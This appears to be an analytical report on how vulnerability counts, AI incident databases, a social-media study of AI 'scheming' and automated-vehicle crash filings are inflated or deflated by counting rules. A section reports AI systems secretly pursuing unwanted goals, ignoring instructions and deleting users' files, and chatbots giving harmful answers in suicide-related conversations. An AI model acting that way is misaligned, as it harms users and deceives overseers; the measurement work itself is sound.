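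Counts from companies that keep their own databases can differ by much more. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 21,667 disclosures in the first half of 2026, up 8%. Epoch AI's data show 34,903 CVEs for the same months, up 44% from the previous half-year. If Flashpoint dates each flaw by its first disclosure, older flaws with new CVE IDs wouldn't raise its 2026 count, which might explain part of the gap.

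A single month can also be a poor baseline. November 2026 had 5.7 times as many CVEs as November 2025, but only 4.3 times as many as the average month of 2025. November 2025 was unusually low partly because Patchstack, a CNA that covers WordPress add-ons, had slowed down during an internal migration, according to Gooding (2025), *November CVEs Fell 25% YoY, Driven by Slowdowns at Major CNAs*.

### GitHub's old advisories and the Linux kernel

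Gamblin's update breaks down the first four months of 2026 by CNA. The "all others" row below is Epoch AI's totals minus Gamblin's figures, so it is approximate.

| CNA | January–April 2025 | January–April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's advisory database | 785 | 4,313 | +3,528 |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | +811 |
| VulDB | 1,419 | 2,210 | +791 |
| Linux | 804 | 1,022 | +218 |
| Chrome | 52 | 252 | +200 |
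| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | +103 |
| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 | −530 |
| Patchstack | 3,219 | 1,828 | −1,391 |
| All others | 7,740 | 8,333 | +593 |
| **Total** | 15,941 | 20,264 | +4,323 |

GitHub publishes security advisories for open-source projects, many of which had only GitHub's own identifier. Gamblin attributes the jump to a larger team and a campaign to give CVE IDs to these existing advisories. VulnCheck, a security company, assigns IDs to vulnerabilities that no other CNA has claimed. Without the IDs from GitHub and VulnCheck, the total would have been about 15,100 in both years.

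Chrome's count almost quintupled and Mozilla's more than doubled, but declines at Patchstack and MITRE offset these increases in the total. The total can therefore stay flat during a real rise in discovery, or grow by more than discovery did.

VulnCheck instead linked the same months' increases at GitHub, Chrome, Mozilla, Apache and other suppliers to AI-assisted discovery, according to *The First CVE Wave* (2026), a summary of its analysis. GitHub confirmed that its own increase was spread over many reporters and projects, but a backlog of old advisories would also come from many projects. Gamblin's explanation is more specific and seems more likely for GitHub, although the update doesn't give the number of old advisories among the 4,313.

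An earlier example is the Linux kernel, whose developers became a CNA in February 2024 and began assigning IDs to thousands of backported bug fixes (fixes copied from a newer version of the software to an older one). The worldwide total rose by 40% that year, from 28,312 to 39,718. Some of that increase came from the kernel developers' broad view of what deserves an ID.

Whether this makes Linux's count inflated or unusually complete is a matter of opinion. Kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman counted 2,308 CVEs for Linux in the first half of 2026, ahead of Google's 1,752 and Microsoft's 843. He complained that other vendors report only the vulnerabilities "they feel like submitting". Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That's a Good Thing* (2026) presents the high count as a sign of responsible reporting. Even if that is right, the ranking doesn't show which software is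 safer, because the vendors count different things.

### How far 2026 exceeded the forecasts

FIRST, an association of security and incident-response teams, forecasts the number of CVEs each year. Published accounts disagree on its 2026 forecast. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives a median of 59,427, with a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673. Gamblin's update gives the February forecast as 43,757 and reports that CVEs were running 46% above it by the end of April.

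*FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) quotes both the 46% and the median forecast of 59,427, but the two are inconsistent. An even four-month share of that forecast is about 19,800, and the total for the first four months was only about 2% higher.

FIRST's February forecast was 59,427 CVEs, the figure Quinn also reports. The lower number probably comes from a separate month-by-month model. It would have meant a fall from 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the announcement of a record year. The 46% is therefore a poor measure of how surprising the spring was.

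The forecasts were much further off for the rest of the year. Gamblin's revised forecast of 65,632 assumed about 5,600 CVEs in November, a third of the actual number. In September, experts projected 96,000 for the year, according to Greig's article *Google* (2026). Epoch AI's count passed 65,632 in September and 96,000 in November. If December matches November, the year will end at about 124,000, above the top of FIRST's original interval.

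### What is behind the rise after April

The monthly total tripled, from 5,649 in April to 17,223 in November, although Gamblin had expected GitHub's growth to level off once it had worked through its old advisories. Nobody appears to have published a full breakdown by CNA for these months, so the share due to backfilling is unknown. Epoch AI gives separate figures only for 21 established organizations and groups the rest as "Other".

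Subtracting Gamblin's January–April figure for Linux from Kroah-Hartman's half-year total leaves about 1,290 CVEs for May and June, a monthly rate two and a half times that of the previous four months. This estimate is rough because Gamblin counts by CNA and Kroah-Hartman by vendor. Greig reports that many of the year's disclosures came from a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink.

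The best evidence that discovery really increased is the jump in serious CVEs at these 21 organizations. Epoch AI's count for them rose from about 1,550 in June to 2,500 in July, five times the record set before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. The list includes GitHub only for flaws in its own products, so the campaign to number old advisories can't have caused this jump.

These 21 established organizations also account for more than half of the overall rise in serious CVEs, so small or new CNAs can't explain most of it. Across all CNAs, the number rated high or critical rose from an average of 1,634 a month in 2025 to 5,421 in July 2026, an increase of about 3,800. The 21 organizations contributed at least 2,000 of that, since they had never published more than about 490 in a month in 2025.

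*Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows nearly the same thing for 20 of these organizations, whose high-severity disclosures rose from 433 in July 2025 to 2,363 a year later. Poleg notes that the rise had begun by February, before Anthropic's announcement. That weakens any argument that the rise began in April, but it doesn't rule out AI as a cause, because people were already using Mythos Preview and earlier models to find bugs.

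Some of the increase may come from people searching more rather than from better tools. Epoch AI acknowledges that interest in finding bugs has grown along with the ability to find them. CVE growth had already sped up once, in October 2022, which Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* places before the AI era. Still, a fivefold jump at a fixed list of organizations seems too large and sudden for the older trend to explain, and AI is very likely a major cause.

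### Counting only the severe ones

A count of serious vulnerabilities is less sensitive to a surge in minor advisories. Epoch AI uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 and rates scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high and scores of 9.0 or above as critical. Serious CVEs grew 2.8-fold from 2025 to December 5, 2026, compared with 2.3-fold for all CVEs, and the serious share rose from 41% to 50%. If old and trivial advisories had driven the whole increase, the serious share would probably have fallen.

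Critical CVEs rose from 8.3% to 10.6% of the total, but Trend Micro reports that the critical share has roughly halved as volume has grown. The two sources may be comparing different years or using different organizations' ratings.

Severity counts also have recording problems. In Epoch AI's data, serious CVEs rose 2.4-fold between 2022 and 2024, but the share of records with no rating fell from 41% to 6% over the same period, so part of the apparent growth comes from CNAs filling in a field they used to leave blank. Epoch AI uses the CNA's own score when there is one, so the organization that decides how many IDs to issue usually also rates the severity of each vulnerability. Ratings can also change later. Revisions to the 2025 data raised the earlier monthly record for the 21 organizations from about 440 to 490.

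The choice of scale makes an even bigger difference. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) uses Google's own ratings instead of CVSS. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that for January to August Google rated as low risk 39% of the vulnerabilities that AI had probably found and 69% of the others. In Epoch AI's data for the same months, only 4% of CVEs were low and 51% were high or critical. About half of new vulnerabilities therefore count as serious in Epoch AI's data, but far fewer do under Google's ratings.

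Google rated 58% of the flaws probably found by AI as medium-risk, compared with 28% of the rest, so the AI finds weren't mostly trivial. Google thinks the difference arises largely because researchers point AI agents at important systems, so the comparison is weak evidence about the flaws AI would find in ordinary software.

### Counting only the exploited ones

Attackers use only a small fraction of published vulnerabilities, so a count of exploited ones is closer to what most defenders care about. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about two-thirds, from 10.5 to 18. Over the same periods, the average number of CVEs published per month rose by 79% in Epoch AI's data, so the number of exploited vulnerabilities grew almost as fast as the number published.

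Most of the growth came from flaws that already had a public patch or disclosure. Zero-days, which attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them, rose only from eight to 11 a month, although there were 22 in August. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to work out from patches how to exploit the flaws being fixed. If so, defenders who find and patch more flaws could also give attackers more flaws to exploit, at least until users install the patches.

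VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows a much smaller rise. Its list of known exploited vulnerabilities grew 10% faster in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of CVEs grew by 45%. The ratio of newly listed exploited vulnerabilities to new CVEs fell from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4%. About 200 CVEs were exploited within 31 days of publication, which VulnCheck considers in line with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025.

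The two sources cover different months and different attacks. VulnCheck's ratio implies about 490 newly listed vulnerabilities in six months, over three times as many as Google counted in eight months. VulnCheck's data also stop in June, before the largest increases in CVEs, and exploitation can come months or years after disclosure. Exploitation has probably risen since 2025, but the size of the increase depends heavily on which list is used.

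Even the count of exploited CVEs depends on who assigns IDs. VulnCheck found that exploited CVEs increased sharply from 2024, about when Patchstack and two other companies began issuing many more IDs for WordPress add-ons. Attackers may have been exploiting similar flaws before then, but the count excludes any flaw without a CVE ID.

Gamblin tried to count how many of the new CVE IDs from GitHub and VulnCheck were for vulnerabilities that need prompt action. A CVE qualified if it was on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities or if a standard model estimated its chance of exploitation at more than 10%. Gamblin projected that under 1% of the two CNAs' CVEs from May to December would qualify. The projection covered only those two CNAs, so it is weak evidence about the later surge at Microsoft, Google and other large vendors.

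The software release may be the most useful unit for people who install updates. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), which summarizes FIRST's mid-year update, reports that companies were fixing more vulnerabilities per release but not releasing updates more often. This finding dates from July, before the monthly total doubled again.

Brinqa's *Patch Tuesday CVE Tracker* (2026) lists three CVE totals for a single monthly Microsoft release: 570 from the security company Qualys, 621 from the bug-buying program ZDI and 622 from Microsoft itself. ZDI's total leaves out about 480 bugs in Microsoft's Edge browser and in Chromium, the code Edge shares with Google's Chrome. Bugs in the shared code should have the same IDs in both browsers, so adding Microsoft's and Google's lists would count them twice.

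## The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor: reports, events and harms

Just as the number of CVE IDs depends on who assigns them, the number of AI incidents depends on who decides whether two news articles describe the same event. Human editors make that decision at the AI Incident Database (AIID), which launched in 2020. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, uses software to make it for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found 1,460 incidents in AIID, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor.

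### How AIID's editors make an incident

AIID's editors follow the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), whose second version is dated October 1, 2026. An incident must be a specific event with an alleged harm or near harm that probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A made-up legal citation counts once a lawyer files it in court, but usually not if someone catches it in a private draft. A chatbot outage doesn't count unless it has serious consequences, however many users it affects.

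The copy of AIID that Mengesha and colleagues used had 6,787 reports (source documents) for 1,405 incidents, or nearly five per incident. A later article, lawsuit or regulator's decision about the same event is normally added as another report on the original incident. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the database still counts one incident. Without this rule, a harm that led to years of litigation could add to the incident count at every stage.

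*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced two more AIID categories for material that doesn't fit this pattern. An issue is a risk that hasn't yet led to a known harm. The paper's example is research showing that small changes to street signs can fool image-recognition software. A variant is a new event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm.

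Variants are meant to save editors' time. If a facial recognition system at a checkpoint kept misidentifying people, editors couldn't research every case from scratch, but they could record the first as an incident and the rest as its variants. Under the numbering scheme McGregor and colleagues proposed, variants share the original incident's number, so they wouldn't raise the incident count. A system that misidentified a thousand people could therefore count as one incident, the same as a system that misidentified one person. Editors may still create separate incidents if merging would hide important differences, such as the people or places involved.

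Atherton and McGregor allow one record for a disinformation campaign and another for a single event within it if the event has, for example, its own victim or consequences that people would want to look up. Editors link the two records and can use the same report to support both, but they aren't supposed to create a record for every post or image. The campaign's harm already includes the harm from its events, so a total can avoid double counting by including either the campaign or its events.

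Some harms have no obvious boundary between one incident and the next. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. AIID records the whole scandal as one incident, although editors could have counted each family's case separately. It also has a single record for a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes. Each of these records counts as one incident in the total, as does a record of one false citation in a court filing.

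### How the OECD monitor makes one

The monitor starts with Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into events. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, about 1,000 of these events a day involve AI. Language models sort them into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. If two of an event's three articles describe only a potential harm, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard.

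The software next compares a summary of each new event with those already in the monitor, and a language model decides whether any of the ten most similar events belongs with the new one. In principle, this step could connect a lawsuit with a death that the monitor recorded months earlier. But the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event.

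Mengesha and colleagues think this window affects the count, since articles about an incident can appear months or years afterward. They also found that the monitor includes "composite narratives", which describe a general pattern or combine many cases.

| What happens | AIID | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Ten articles cover one event in the same week | One incident with ten reports | One entry, if the software groups them correctly |
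| Someone sues over that event a year later | Another report on the same incident | Probably a second entry |
| The same system harms someone else in the same way | A variant or a new incident | Depends on how the software groups the articles |
| An article describes a pattern without a specific event | Usually an issue | Sometimes an incident |
| A risk hasn't yet caused harm | An issue | A hazard |

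### Where the gap comes from

The monitor has ten times as many entries as AIID with hazards included, and 6.3 times as many without them. Counting hazards is a difference in scope, because AIID keeps issues separate from incidents. Mengesha and colleagues don't estimate how much of the remaining gap is due to scope and how much to merging, and no one else appears to have done so.

Part of the difference between the two trackers must come from how they find their material. The OECD monitor searches the news automatically in many languages. AIID relies on people to submit reports, and 123 named contributors supplied 84% of its 5,866 submissions.

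Poor merging of articles about the same incident could also explain much of the gap between the two totals. If AIID counted every report as an incident, its total would be about 7,000, or three-quarters of the monitor's 9,218. The monitor does group articles, so overall it must merge better than that, but on one topic it comes close to not merging at all. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries about chatbots and self-harm in the monitor for 2025, and 12 in AIID. After they removed composite narratives and duplicates, the monitor's 77 entries came down to three individual cases, while AIID's 12 included six.

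Chatbot suicides are a poor basis for estimating that ratio across the whole monitor, because they attract unusually heavy coverage and many lawsuits, the conditions most likely to produce duplicates. A better estimate would come from taking a few hundred random entries in the monitor and counting how many describe an event that AIID also has, an event that AIID lacks, or no single event.

### What the yearly totals can show

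The most widely quoted incident counts probably come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which gives AIID totals of 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The annual number had stayed below 100 until 2022. For the OECD monitor, the report gives a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326. An average month in the monitor therefore has nearly as many entries as AIID has for all of 2025.

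AIID's increase of 129 incidents between the two years is too large to be chance, since the difference would have a standard error of about 24 if incidents were independent. But the total depends on a fairly small group of contributors, and it could have risen noticeably if a few of them had more free time in 2025. Stanford HAI also notes that AIID's manual process is slow and favors English-language media and prominent cases.

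Annual totals also depend on when they are counted. AIID's editors date an incident by when the harm happened, and use the date of a lawsuit or article only if they can't establish that, so a lawsuit filed in 2026 can add an incident to 2024. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, which republishes the AI Index figures, warns that AIID keeps updating past years. The 55% increase is a fair comparison if Stanford counted each year soon after it ended. If it counted both years in early 2026, 2024 had an extra year to gain incidents, and the true growth is probably higher.

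In November 2024 the OECD monitor switched from older machine-learning techniques, documented in the OECD's *Event Registry data*, to language models. The OECD is relabeling the older entries with the new method, but until it finishes, any trend across that date partly reflects the switch. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* avoids some of these difficulties by using each theme's share of coverage instead of the total. Growth that affects every theme equally doesn't change these shares, but a theme with many lawsuits could still gain extra entries.

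Counts for individual companies are even less stable. Atherton and McGregor point out that merging two names for one organization can change its count without any new incident. They also warn against treating incident counts as safety rates without a good measure of how much people use the systems.

The rise from 233 to 362 is good evidence that AIID is documenting more harm involving AI. Use of AI also grew quickly, so actual harm probably increased too. But the totals can't show whether AI became more dangerous per user.

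### Two records in 2024, twelve in 2025

Mengesha and colleagues ran into most of these problems when they tried to work out in how many US conversations about suicide or self-harm a chatbot had encouraged it or failed to discourage it. They used a language model to look for matching AIID records and estimate the number of harms in each. They also searched the OECD monitor and estimated the true number of such conversations from other data.

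| What counts as one | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID record | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Individual case in AIID | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| Harm that the model assigned to AIID records | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | Over 5,000-fold |
| Matching OECD entry | 8 | 77 | 9.6-fold |
| Individual case in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
| Harmful conversation, estimated from other data | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

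The two AIID records from 2024 are both individual suicides. The 12 from 2025 consist of six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three reports of safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers, and three composite records:

- The American Psychological Association warned about chatbots on Character.AI, a companion service.
- OpenAI published a statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.
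- An assessment of several platforms found chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harms, including suicide and self-harm.

Two records, the OpenAI statement and the assessment of personas, account for almost all of the increase to between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. The other ten records probably contributed only about 14 to 25 harms, judging by the last digits of those two totals.

OpenAI's figure covers users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT may have responded well to many of them, so the figure doesn't measure the harm in question. The model seems to have counted conversations in which harm was possible as actual harm.

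The AIID records are also too few to establish a trend. The team's rule is to draw no conclusion if either period has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two. The paper still cites the AIID counts as pointing in the same direction as its main estimate. The rise from two individual cases to six could easily be chance. If the underlying rate had stayed the same and the cases were independent, eight cases would split at least this unevenly about 29% of the time.

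Mengesha and colleagues compared the language model's judgments about which records matched with those of human raters. The model agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with each other, although the test was too small to prove much. The published agreement scores don't cover the harm estimates, which are the numbers that were wrong here.

The same procedure gave similarly erratic results on other topics.

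| Topic and periods | Matching AIID records | Harms assigned to them |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, 2022 and 2024 | 6, then 6 | 6, then 15–71 |
| Investment scams with deepfakes, 2024 and 2025 | 13, then 21 | 13–1,101, then 23–970,166 |
| AI-assisted breaches of large financial firms, years to October 2024 and 2025 | 1, then 2 | 1, then 11–42 |

The number of wrongful-arrest records stayed the same, as did the number of cases documented by the American Civil Liberties Union (two each year), but the harm estimate more than doubled. The number of investment-scam records rose 1.6-fold, close to the 1.5-fold rise in all investment-fraud complaints to the FBI. The harm estimates for those scams range so widely that they are consistent with either a large rise or a large fall. In all these cases the number of records seems the safer figure, mainly because no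 single record can change it by much.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database that overcounts some incidents is probably a reasonable lower bound, since so much harm goes unreported. That is plausible for harmful chatbot conversations, if there are millions of them. It's less convincing for a rare harm that nearly always makes the news, because duplicates or one badly inflated record could easily push the count above the true number.

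### Estimating exposure separately

The paper's main proposal is to estimate harm and exposure separately and then compare their growth. Exposure is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, which in this example is the number of US conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm.

No one publishes that number, so the team estimated it from several sources. They used ChatGPT's user figures, its share of web traffic and the US share of its users to estimate that weekly US chatbot users rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to each week's users gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

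To estimate the number of harmful conversations, they used OpenAI's tests of how its models respond in such conversations. They estimated that the default model gave an undesirable response about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. These rates give about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

On these estimates, harm from chatbots rose 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues use the term "mitigating" for this pattern, in which total harm rises but harm per conversation falls.

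They are only moderately confident in that label. To test it, they assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and drew random values within those margins. Their formulas imply that harm per conversation fell by more than about 5% in 82% of draws. A final adjustment moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is in doubt. The result is 59% for "mitigating", 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating" (a rise in harm per conversation).

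Using a year as the period also affects the answer. The same inputs give about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). The yearly total rose by two-thirds even though the weekly number ended slightly below where it started, because the weekly number climbed until the middle of 2025 and dropped only when the newer models arrived. The paper acknowledges that its method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

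The absolute numbers are probably too high, because OpenAI ran its tests on conversations it called "challenging" and its models presumably did better on ordinary ones. The trend could still be right if the tests were equally hard throughout. The team also applied ChatGPT's rates to every chatbot, although ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to 60% over the two years. Most of the well-known suicide cases involve teenagers. Companion services are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. The finding that conversations became safer is therefore plausible for ChatGPT but much more doubtful for services like Character.AI.

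Often there isn't enough data to estimate exposure. The team tried the method on four other topics and could not classify three of them. Criminals don't report their failed scams and cyberattacks, and no one keeps a full record of how often US police run facial recognition searches. The exception was automated vehicles, whose crashes companies must report by law.

Even so, estimating exposure seems worthwhile, because readers will take a raw count as a measure of danger. A rate based on a rough denominator, with stated margins of error, is more informative.

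### Matching reports automatically

As submissions grow, AIID's editors will have trouble matching every report to an incident by hand. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could help. The study used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from AIID to compare seven methods of ranking incidents by their similarity to a given report.

The best method was a small language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It put the right incident in its top three suggestions for 98.2% of the test reports, against 58.4% for a standard keyword search. The paper's other ranking score implies that the right incident came first about 94% to 95% of the time. With only the titles, the top-three rate fell to 77.2%.

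Russo and colleagues also trained the model on progressively more reports, added in chronological order. They describe the improvement as consistent, but the top-three rate rose from 92.1% to 94.0%, fell to 88.3%, and then rose to 95.3%.

These results are good for a tool that suggests matches to an editor, but they are much weaker evidence that software could count incidents. Every report in the test belonged to an incident already on the list, so the model never had to recognize a new incident, the step that increases the total. The team also appears to have split the data by report instead of by incident, so the model may have trained on other articles about the incidents in the test, much as vulnerability detectors can train on copies of their test functions.

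Small matching errors can change the total a lot because there are so many reports per incident. Of the 3,805 reports, about 2,990 are follow-ups to an incident already reported. If software mistook 5% of these for new events, it would add about 150 false incidents to the 815, an increase of 18%. If it mistook 5% of the new events for follow-ups, it would lose only about 41, or 5%. An automatic tracker with equal error rates in both directions will therefore tend to overcount, which fits what Mengesha and colleagues found in the OECD monitor.

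### Counting scheming incidents from social media

News coverage misses many small failures, such as a coding assistant deleting one user's files. To find such failures, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched the social media site X for posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that might show an AI system scheming (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026, *Scheming in the wild*). The researchers define scheming as secretly pursuing goals that the system's users or developers don't want. They considered only posts with an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.

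| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a language model flagged as possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging | 698 |
| Incidents that scored at least 6 | 182 |
| Incidents that scored at least 7 | 30 |

The 183,420 items that the abstract calls transcripts are posts flagged by a model instructed to include borderline cases. Fewer than one in 200 reached a score of 5.

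The 698 incidents include behavior that is only "scheming-related", such as an AI system openly ignoring an instruction. About 74% of the incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counts, so counting only higher scores would have cut the total to 182. The scoring model's ratings did match a human consensus well on a sample of 52 posts, at least as closely as two human experts matched each other.

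The researchers merged posts in three stages. Software first grouped posts that described an event in similar language. It then merged groups that involved the same AI product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their texts were similar enough. Finally, the team checked 14 viral incidents by hand to make sure each appeared only once.

The 60-day window should catch late posts that the OECD monitor's four-day window would miss, but it could also merge separate events. For example, if Claude deleted two people's files a month apart and they described it in similar words, the software could count one event instead of two. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make errors in both directions.

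They found that incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Flagged posts rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts with a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. Merging errors are unlikely to explain the difference. For incidents to have grown only as fast as flagged posts, about 208 of the last month's 319 would have to be duplicates that all three stages missed.

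Growth in exposure is a more likely explanation. The study compares incidents with the number of posts, which shows that people weren't just complaining more about AI. It doesn't estimate how many people were using AI agents or how much they let them do. If this use grew fivefold over the same months, the count could have risen this much even if each agent misbehaved no more often than before.

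## Company filings: automated-vehicle crashes and child-abuse material

The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor depend on what journalists cover and what volunteers submit. US law requires some companies to report certain events, which should catch many that never reach the news. But the number of filings can be higher or lower than the number of events. The US road-safety agency has received more filings about automated-driving crashes than there were crashes, while the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material received fewer reports in 2024 than there were incidents.

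### Several filings for one crash

In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a Standing General Order that requires named manufacturers and operators, currently 106, to report crashes that meet its criteria. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays fully engaged. A crash counts only if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it.

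The original rules made duplicate reports inevitable. For some crashes, a company had to send one report within a day and another within ten days, according to NHTSA (2021). Suppliers had to report too. Auto Innovators (2021), a trade group for carmakers, gave the example of a car with a camera, a radar and processors from three different suppliers. If it crashed with Level 2 assistance on, the carmaker and all three suppliers would each have to file a report, so one vehicle in one crash would produce four reports.

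An amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025 ended most of this duplication. According to NHTSA's page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, only one company now generally has to report each crash, unless another has different information. Companies must still file an update when they learn something materially new.

The public data files have fields for finding duplicates. An updated report keeps its Report ID but gets a new Report Version. NHTSA adds a Same Incident ID to connect different reports of one crash, and a Same Vehicle ID to connect one vehicle's crashes. To count crashes, an analyst keeps the latest version of each report and then one report per Same Incident ID. This can miss duplicates if a company leaves out or mistypes a vehicle's identification number, because NHTSA may then be unable to link the reports.

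### From 3,773 filings to 2,668 crashes

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) applied these steps to all automated-driving filings from 2021 to August 2026 and also dropped crashes outside its scope.

| Step | Rows left | Rows removed | Reason for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All filings | 3,773 | | |
| Keep the latest version of each report | 3,336 | 437 | Duplicate |
| Keep crashes with the automated system confirmed on | 3,253 | 83 | Scope |
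| Keep crashes on public roads | 3,031 | 222 | Scope |
| Keep one report per crash | 2,668 | 363 | Duplicate |

The number of filings is 41% higher than the number of crashes, but only 800 of the 1,105 removed rows were duplicates; the other 305 were outside the study's scope. Excluding those 305, each crash produced about 1.3 filings on average. Jang then used a language model to read the written accounts and removed another 218 incidents, mainly because the automated system hadn't been engaged, which left 2,450.

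The Same Incident ID seems reliable, since Jang found only five pairs of reports it had not linked. It links 149 groups of reports from Cruise and its parent company General Motors, and 139 from Waymo and its contractor Transdev. These two partnerships probably explain most of the 363 duplicates in the last step. An operator with a partner that also had to report could therefore have twice as many filings as an operator without one, with the same number of crashes.

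The 2025 amendment also affects trends in raw filings. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about the paperwork the order creates, NHTSA expects 5,425 initial reports of automated-driving crashes a year and 112 updates, or only about 1.02 filings per crash. A chart of raw filings that spans June 2025 would therefore understate any growth in crashes.

The 5,425 figure is a planning estimate and shouldn't be quoted as a crash count. Jang found only 1,622 in-scope crashes for 2025 and the first eight months of 2026 combined.

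Removing duplicates doesn't make counts from before and after the amendment fully comparable, because the amendment also narrowed which crashes must be reported. A crash with no more than $1,000 of expected damage and no serious consequences is now reportable only if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. A trend across the change would be more reliable if it used only crashes reportable under both sets of rules, such as those in which an airbag deployed.

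### Why company totals are hard to compare

NHTSA warns against using the totals to rank companies. The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. A company whose cars transmit crash data immediately will also learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning system for safety defects and didn't design it for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that a count without a measure of exposure mixes a system's behavior with the scale of its use.

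Companies also fill in the same form differently. For a driverless car, Waymo enters "None" as the driver type, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Of the 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 that Jang examines, 456 have "None" as the driver type, including 455 Waymo crashes and no Cruise crashes. Including remote operators raises the driverless total to 576, with 121 from companies other than Waymo. An analyst who counted only the "None" entries could easily conclude that Cruise had no driverless crashes.

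The number of serious crashes also depends on when companies tow their vehicles. Jang defines a crash as serious if it caused an injury above a certain level, set off an airbag or led to a tow. By this rule, 1,052 of the 2,450 crashes were serious. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Jang attributes the gap to fleet operators, who tow any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. If tows count only when the other vehicle is towed, the number of serious crashes falls to 384.

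### Crashes and crashed vehicles

A collision between two cars counts as one crash or two crashed vehicles. Either unit is fine if an analyst uses it consistently, but a company's figures are often in one unit and the figures for human drivers in the other.

Suppose human drivers in a city travel 100 million miles and have 100 two-car crashes and 25 single-car crashes. That makes 125 crashes and 225 crashed vehicles.

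| | Count | Rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 125 | 1.25 |
| Crashed vehicles | 225 | 2.25 |

Suppose a robotaxi fleet is exactly as safe as these drivers and travels four million miles. About nine of its vehicles will crash, a rate of 2.25 per million miles. Nearly all of the fleet's two-car crashes will be with cars outside the fleet, so each will involve only one fleet vehicle, and the fleet will also have about nine crashes. Comparing the fleet's rate of 2.25 with the human crash rate of 1.25 would make the fleet look 80% worse.

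The mistake arises because the human total includes the miles of both cars in a collision, while the fleet total includes only one car's miles. The crashed-vehicle rate equals the crash rate times the average number of vehicles per crash, which is 1.8 in this example.

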